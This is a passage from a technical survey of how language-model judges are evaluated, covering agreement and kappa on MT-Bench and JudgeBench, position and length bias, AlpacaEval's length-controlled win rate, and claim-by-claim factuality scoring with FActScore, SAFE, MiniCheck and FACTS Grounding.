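That is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. On the same assumption, the agreement they found between pairs of people (63% on the opening questions and 67% on the follow-ups) corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence against a judge, because people's agreement with one another is barely higher.

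Chance agreement can create a large gap between raw agreement and kappa when one label dominates. In *VADE* (2026), a judge and two human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the individual items in finance and law answers, but kappa was 0.77. Both sides passed more than 90% of the items, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance.

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. At 0.192, a judge picks the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models were mostly less biased, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were more biased than GPT-4o.

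A judge with low position bias can still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the bias figure. A check of a judge should therefore include both its bias and how often its verdicts change. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs after a swap, almost as often as Qwen. Some of those flips are probably random, since MiniMax was the least repeatable of the 17 judges that the researchers ran several times.

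Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992 and 0.988, and also had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this a "consistency–bias paradox", although a judge that consistently favours one position will naturally give repeatable verdicts. But high repeatability doesn't imply position bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable judge and had little of it.

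### JudgeBench: pairs with a correct answer

Most MT-Bench questions have no single correct answer, so a judge's choices can only be compared with people's opinions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can recognise correct answers. They took hard questions with checkable answers from existing tests of college-level knowledge, logic, maths and programming, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style gives little hint of which is correct.

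Tan and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. GPT-4o scored 57%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, 81% at its highest reasoning setting and 71% at its lowest. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 51%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is too harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin for each order would pick the correct answer both times on only 25% of the pairs.

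In the tests by Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench separated the judges far more clearly than MT-Bench did. Kappa ran from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but well-separated ones on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606). MT-Bench probably separates judges less because its human voters disagree with one another, which limits how high any judge can score.

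JudgeBench puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because the pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answered unreliably. Tan and colleagues tested this effect by building a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers to 45% on those built from its own.

The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B shifted the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives this shift as 14 places and the results section as 15. The listed kappas support 15, since only Mixtral scored lower than Llama on JudgeBench.) By those kappas, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

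Llama's shift of 15 places matters less than its size suggests, because the MT-Bench ranks mean little. Its kappa there was only 0.025 above that of the judge in 13th place. Its JudgeBench kappa of 0.283 is more worrying, because it means Llama often couldn't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Llama also became more sensitive to answer order, changing its verdict after a swap on 25% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 8% on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 4% on MT-Bench to 2% on JudgeBench. Answer order seems to affect judges most when they can't find a better reason to choose.

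### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate at judging pairs of answers to JudgeBench questions as at solving the questions themselves, even though a judge has the answers in front of it. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% to 65% on both. But the results differed widely between subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the coding questions and judged only 26% of the coding pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 38% and judged 64% correctly. The averages also don't show whether a model misjudges the same questions that it fails to solve.

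Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked this question by question in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The figures below show the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa.

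| Judge | Solved, no reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

All five judges did much worse on questions they hadn't solved. The last column suggests that this was mainly because they didn't know the correct answer, since a human-written reference restored most or all of the lost agreement. Other things that can make harder questions harder to grade, such as longer or more confusing answers, seem to have mattered less. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o graded one answer at a time. On questions it hadn't solved, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with one.

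The reference has to be correct, though. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its kappa for pairs fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also had all five judges grade single answers to the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that contained a deliberate error. Having a person check a model's answer may therefore give much of the benefit of having them write one from scratch. Skipping the check is risky, because MT-Bench comes with GPT-4's reference answers for its maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

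A model that can solve a question may still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues describe a simple arithmetic problem about a man buying books, with the answer $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 got $280 when it solved the problem alone, but as a judge it called $295 correct, wrongly adding 100, 90 and 90 to get that total.

In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers in front of it. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt and was then given that solution as a reference, which works only if the solution is right.

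### How far newer models have closed the gap

On questions like those in JudgeBench, the best models have largely closed the gap. Without a reference, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 67% of the time in the same tests. But newer models can probably solve most of these questions, so the results are weak evidence of how they grade questions they still can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues tested only older judges, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and neither Norman and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues split their results by whether the judge had solved the question.

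Other work from 2026 suggests that judges still benefit from references. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they can be too generous when they have no reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and bad answers, was 0.645 without help and 0.919 with a reference. Part of that gain is mechanical, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference.

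A small test in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had a similar result. GPT-5.4 graded a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and its average for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. Its agreement with people on correctness was low, with a kappa of only 0.14. Agreement was higher, with a kappa of 0.40, on whether the answers stuck to the retrieved policy text, which GPT-5.4 could check directly.

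References work best when a question has one acceptable answer. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave a judge reference summaries, the judge seemed to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically uncertain. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges relying only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

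Judges may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. Krumdick and colleagues also saw cases where a judge spotted the deliberate error in a reference and correctly overruled it. Overruling the reference is useful when it is wrong, but harmful when the judge is mistaken or its knowledge is out of date.

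The difficulty is greatest for new models that may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's errors with a set of human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

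## AlpacaEval: length, format and style

AlpacaEval is a chatbot leaderboard built on pairwise comparison. Stanford researchers designed it to track their own chatbot, Alpaca, during development. It later became a popular public ranking, which gave other developers a reason to find out what raised a model's score. Writing longer answers was one of the easiest ways to raise it.

### How verdicts become a win rate

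AlpacaEval has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's demo page. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer each one. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of the 805 probabilities, as a percentage, is the model's win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Because each model is compared only with the baseline, ranking 100 models takes 100 sets of comparisons, while comparing every model with every other would take 4,950.

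The random order evens out position bias, but the designers did not control for length or style, because people had shown similar preferences in the data the designers analysed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered by adding to several models' prompts a sentence asking either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer that still gave all the necessary information.

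GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 18.3% that Mixtral, which normally beat it, scored with ordinary answers. Outputs with no useful content have also won high scores on leaderboards of this kind.

### Setting the length term to zero

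Dubois and colleagues left the judge as it was and corrected its verdicts afterwards. They fitted a formula to the verdicts, then used it to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long:

win probability = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

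length = φ × tanh(d / s)

Here d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. φ, estimated from the verdicts, measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length for this model. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. The length term is 0.76φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96φ for an answer two standard deviations longer.

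Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0. If the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.61, the sum is 0.21 and the win probability is 55%. With the length term set to zero, the sum is −0.4 and the probability falls to 40%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted probabilities over all the instructions, and the baseline still scores exactly 50%.

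The table shows how the correction changed the win rates (in %) from the prompting experiment.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
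| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly changes between the concise and the detailed prompt, but Claude 2.1's still rises by 12 points. Either the correction is incomplete or Claude's detailed answers were better, and the win rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Correcting for length also reordered the leaderboard. Snorkel's tuned version of the open model Mistral gave answers nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's and had a higher raw win rate, 34.9% against 29.0%. After the correction, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias, although a model can also become wordy without anyone tuning it for the leaderboard.

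Across 38 models, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94 for the old one. The improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Two simpler corrections did slightly less well. Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96, and averaging the results for longer and shorter answers separately gave 0.95.

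Developers can game the length correction by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, because the formula then attributes the losses to length and largely discounts them. In a test on GPT-4's outputs, the correction raised a raw score of 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

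### When length is part of quality

One objection to the length correction is that an answer may be longer because it contains more. A chatbot that explains five causes of a war will usually write more than one that explains two, and many readers would rightly prefer the fuller answer. The regression can't separate this extra content from padding. If the judge prefers a model's longer answers because they are more complete, that preference becomes part of φ, and the correction removes it too. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption of equal length as a limitation.

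Part of Dubois and colleagues' reply is that length may be a fair sign of quality at first, but stops being one when developers lengthen answers to raise the score. The Chatbot Arena result also supports them. Its visitors were free to reward long answers, so if the correction had mostly removed real quality, the ranking should have matched their votes less closely, but it matched them more closely. However, the visitors may have been swayed by surface features themselves, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, and a better ranking of 38 models doesn't mean that the correction is right for each of them.

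A more direct test is to change an answer's length or format while keeping its content the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Three studies from 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on unaltered MT-Bench answers and calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that validation no longer needs to emphasize length bias under standard pairwise prompts, but warned that they had used only one prompt.

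Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of answers designed to differ only in length or only in format. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions and then padded versions that added no new facts. It also wrote 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer (or formatted) version minus the share on which it prefers the other. If there are no ties, a length bias score of 0.44 means that the judge chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

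*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University published in November 2026, started from cases where judges and people disagreed. From these, the researchers derived features that seemed to sway the judges. They then took cases where judge and people had agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judge changed its verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, recasting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, with an average reversal rate of 28.6%. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% of verdicts, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. (The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the average of all five features, which is actually 16%.)

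GPT-4o was a judge in all three studies.

| Study | Answers compared | Measure | Across judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Chatbots' original answers | Correlation of length with verdict | 0.0004 to 0.0103 | 0.0031 |
| Soumik, length | Short and padded answers | Net preference for longer | −0.12 to +0.44 | −0.04 |
| Soumik, format | Prose and markdown | Net preference for markdown | +0.10 to +0.76 | +0.10 |
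| *Auditing the Judge* | Answers before and after list rewrites | Verdicts reversed | 28.6% on average | 39.4% |

The first two studies must disagree about length because of differences in their tests rather than their models, since all five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman's 21. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.0011 in one study and a net preference for longer answers of +0.44 in the other.

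### Could a raw correlation have found the bias?

A correlation between length and verdict reflects both the judge's bias and any real tendency of longer answers to be better. A fair judge would show a positive correlation on a test set where the longer answers are mostly better. A biased judge could show none where the longer answers are mostly worse, because its bias and the difference in quality would cancel out. Readers would need the same correlation for the human votes to interpret the judge's correlation. Norman and colleagues cite Dubois and colleagues for their measure, but it lacks the terms for model and instruction that Dubois's regression uses to account for quality.

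The correlations are also surprisingly small. The chatbots in MT-Bench differ widely in strength, and stronger ones often give fuller answers, so even a fair judge would normally show some positive correlation. Each judge gave about 4,800 verdicts (2,391 pairs in two orders). Across that many verdicts, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.014 in either direction, and all 21 values are smaller than that.

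An error in combining the two orders could produce such figures for almost any judge. When the answers swap places, the length difference should change sign. If the calculation kept the original sign, a preference for longer answers would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two would nearly cancel. This is only a conjecture, but others could check it once Norman and colleagues release the individual verdicts, as they plan to. Until then, their result is weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

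### What the controlled tests show

Soumik's length scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. He concludes that some judges favour length while Claude favours brevity. The preference for length is fairly clear in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude's score reflects a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Sixteen of the 50 "padded" answers were also shorter than the originals. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so those pairs don't test a preference for padding.

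He also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked the judges to compare them with the full versions. All five judges chose the full version at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o don't simply prefer short answers. We learn little about the other three from this test, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass.

The preference for formatting was much stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude +0.68 and Llama +0.40. Soumik showed every pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain this preference.

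But formatting can make an answer easier to read, so he and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it on 97% of the same pairs, Claude on 83% and GPT-4o on 53%. Two people are a very small panel, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, Gemini's nearly uniform preference is hard to justify when the human readers were so evenly divided.

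Judges' preference for markdown also varies with the subject of the question. Claude preferred markdown every time for maths and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's overall score was +0.10, but its preferences ran in opposite directions, with +0.40 for factual questions and −0.45 for creative writing. Each of these figures comes from only ten questions, but they show how a judge with a low average can still be biased on a particular kind of task.

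This may partly explain why GPT-4o looks nearly neutral in Soumik's study and easily swayed in *Auditing the Judge*, where it also reversed 36.6% of its verdicts after changes in length. In Soumik's score, preferences in opposite directions cancel out, while a reversal rate counts every change. The studies also rewrite answers differently. Turning prose into markdown changes only the layout, but a "comprehensive" list may well cover more points, or seem to. If a rewrite improves an answer, the judge may be right to change its verdict.

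Some verdicts would also change after any rewrite because the two answers were close. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) allows for this by counting only changes beyond what chance would produce. Averaged over twelve bias tests, GPT-4o changed 8.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and a median of 9.7 for five judges from 2026. GPT-4o was less biased than its predecessor, but newer judges haven't clearly improved on it.

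This fits Gu and colleagues' view that biases specific to judging are unlikely to disappear just because the underlying models improve. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias, including length, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of them. In October, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google still warns, in its guidance on auditing judges, about a preference for longer answers and undue weight on formatting.

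### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt with no remedy. His main results cover the plain prompt and four remedies: judging in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict, scoring five criteria with a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, and combining all three. The table shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with ties included.

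| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Combining the methods helped most, raising agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by about 7 points, and judging in both orders raised Flash's by nearly 5. The rubric alone produced no significant gain, and no method clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. With the combined method, Flash had the highest agreement of all and cost about a tenth of a cent per judgment, roughly a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

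Agreement improved under the combined method, but the preference for longer answers also rose in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. It went from +0.44 to +0.56 in Llama, from +0.24 to +0.36 in Flash, from −0.04 to +0.28 in GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.14 in Claude. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from +0.40 to +0.32.

Some of the gain in agreement may have come from Flash calling more ties. People called a tie on 24% of the comparisons, while Flash did so on 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. More ties weren't enough by themselves, since GPT-4o went from 4% to 21% with almost no gain in agreement.

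Recording conflicting verdicts as ties can also lower a judge's accuracy. Soumik tested the same remedies on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy there, by 11 points for GPT-4o and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a tie is always wrong on these pairs. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, lowered no judge's accuracy and raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

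Step-by-step reasoning also reduced style bias the most, lowering Claude's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both remained strongly biased. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but neither was among the nine methods he compared. Removing the formatting would also remove any real gain in readability.

A regression like the one for AlpacaEval can also correct for style, since Dubois and colleagues note that terms can be added for other features, such as the presence of lists. *Auditing the Judge* tested a broadly similar correction that didn't require retraining the judges. EconoTimes reports that it reversed about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

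## FActScore and SAFE: checking long answers claim by claim

An answer can be well organised and well written and still get its facts wrong. Being faithful to a given source is also different from being true. If a hospital record lists a 45-year-old patient as 54, a summary that gives the age as 54 is faithful but false. A summary that adds the patient's occupation from outside the record is unfaithful, even if the occupation is right.

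A model can get better at answering factual questions while becoming less faithful to documents it is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model answered more factual questions correctly from memory (76% against 63%) and with web search (84% against 64%), but scored lower on faithfulness to a supplied document (69% against 74%).

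The traditional test of faithfulness uses an entailment model, which predicts whether a document supports a given sentence. G-Eval applies the same idea to a whole summary, asking a general language model for one consistency grade. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so we learn little from a single grade. FActScore and SAFE therefore split the answer into short claims and check each one.

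### FActScore: the share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how much of a chatbot's biography of a person Wikipedia supports. Take an invented example:

> Lena Harrow was a marine biologist, born in Leeds in 1951. She discovered two species of crab and won the Alder Prize in 1990.

A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A search tool then finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. Finally, a judge model receives the claim and its passages with the question "True or False?".

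| Atomic claim | Wikipedia page on Harrow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Harrow was a marine biologist. | Same | Supported |
| Lena Harrow was born in Leeds. | Same | Supported |
| Lena Harrow was born in 1951. | Born in 1953 | Not supported |
| She discovered two species of crab. | Same | Supported |
| She won the Alder Prize in 1990. | No mention | Not supported |

FActScore = supported claims / all claims = 3 / 5 = 60%

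A model's overall score is its average score across the biographies it writes, excluding those it declines to write. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as an invented prize.

The score measures support from a chosen source. Min and colleagues define it that way because sources can conflict and users trust different ones. The claim that Harrow won the prize may well be true, but it still counts against the biography because the page doesn't mention it.

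To get human labels, the researchers paid freelancers to check three systems' biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The researchers then compared the overall scores from several automatic judges with the human scores (all in %).

| Who labelled the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
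|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA, with passages and a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Random labels | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

(The second check measures how well another model can predict the words of the claim, and a claim has to pass both.)

The paper's headline error of less than 2 percentage points depends on using LLaMA to judge the first two systems and ChatGPT to judge PerplexityAI. No single judge came that close on all three, so Min and colleagues recommend running both judges on any new model.

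An accurate overall score also doesn't mean the individual labels are right, because wrongly passed claims and wrongly failed claims can cancel out. Even random labels come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at judging single claims, but most of its mistakes were passing unsupported claims, which raised the overall scores it gave. FActScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to finding errors in a particular biography.

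### SAFE: web search and a reward for coverage

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*. SAFE splits text into claims with FActScore's prompt, then adds three steps. First, a model rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so "She won the Alder Prize in 1990" becomes "Lena Harrow won the Alder Prize in 1990". Next, it drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. Finally, it runs several Google searches for each remaining claim, five by default, and decides whether the results support the claim. If a search finds the prize committee's announcement, four of the five claims about Harrow are now supported.

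Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the relevance check also removes claims that could have been checked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, left it out of their system because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. But Min's annotators had marked roughly 15% of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. The check may therefore be worth keeping when grading systems that search the web.

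SAFE also changes the score. A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing less and keeping to what it knows best. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the supported share fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. SAFE's score, F1@K, balances this share (precision) against a measure of coverage (recall):

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

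F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

S is the number of supported claims, N is the number of unsupported ones, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage. If S is 0, the score is 0.

With K set to 10, Harrow's biography has a precision of 4/5 = 0.8 and a recall of 4/10 = 0.4, so its score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.53. The table compares it with a longer biography and with a single safe sentence.

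| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Harrow's biography | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Longer biography | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The longer biography scores much higher when K is 10 and slightly lower when K is 4, so the choice of K can decide which answer ranks higher. Song and colleagues use the same formula in VeriScore and set K to the median number of claims in all the answers being compared. Adding wordier models to the comparison can then lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower K and more generous scores.

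*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. That seems more informative, since readers can decide for themselves how much detail they want. Neither approach shows whether an answer covers the right facts. For questions about pictures, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question and had a judge check how many the answer contained. The judge's coverage scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with people's. Such lists are a better standard than K, but someone has to write one for every question.

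### How well SAFE agrees with people

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the human labels from the FActScore study and found that the two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 disagreements and labelled those claims themselves, with full access to the internet. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and concluded that it does better than human annotators.

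The original annotators had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. An annotator who correctly marked a claim as missing from Wikipedia would be counted as wrong if another website confirmed it. The result shows that web search can settle many claims that Wikipedia can't, and perhaps that some annotators were careless, but not that SAFE is more accurate than people who have the same search tools. The comparison also leaves out claims on which SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake.

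Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority label served as the standard. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.77. Zhao's own system, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google once for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| System | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
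|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's low figure comes partly from the same mismatch, because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, while the human checkers used the whole web. SAFE and BAFE both search the web, so their figures are more comparable. SAFE ran five times as many searches per claim as BAFE and still did worse. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results and suspect that the extra results distracted the judge.

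All these tests used biographies, which consist mostly of names, dates and events. Song and colleagues point out that the tests therefore don't show how SAFE performs on other kinds of text.

### MiniCheck: a small model for checking sources

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents small entailment models that check claims against a source already at hand, so no search is needed. They are trained on examples that GPT-4 helped to write. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only together, and then a document containing both. For "Harrow worked in Scotland", the sentences might be that she worked at the Fenwick Laboratory and that the laboratory is in Scotland. GPT-4 then wrote another document that leaves out one of the sentences and so no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to learn to combine information and to detect when a piece is missing.

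The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of claims, each paired with a document and a human label. Most of the claims come from language models. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50% no matter how common each label is.

The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and averaged 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% and above the 70.4% of AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker. Checking all 13,000 claims cost about $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. At MiniCheck's price, a developer can check every answer a system gives instead of a sample.

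A checker that matches GPT-4 can still be unreliable. Both models scored about 59%, not much better than guessing, on ExpertQA, a set based on questions from experts, but 86% and 88% on another set, REVEAL. With results this uneven, an average over ten sets gives little idea of how a checker will do on a new kind of text.

Splitting the sentences into atomic claims before checking them made little difference. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points, at twice the cost, and the best MiniCheck model's score fell by 1.4. Most of the sentences contained only two to four facts, and a capable checker can apparently handle that many at once. Splitting can still help to find evidence and to show which part of a sentence is wrong.

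*CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting claims into parts helped more on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim but contradicts the third, a checker that sees the whole claim may pass it. Checking the parts separately exposes the contradiction, as long as one refuted part is enough to fail the claim. A majority vote across the parts would still pass the claim. The paper also found signs that splitting too finely adds noise.

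### FACTS Grounding: several judges and a test for evasion

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks long answers against source documents. Its benchmark has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This is much stricter than FActScore, since an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails.

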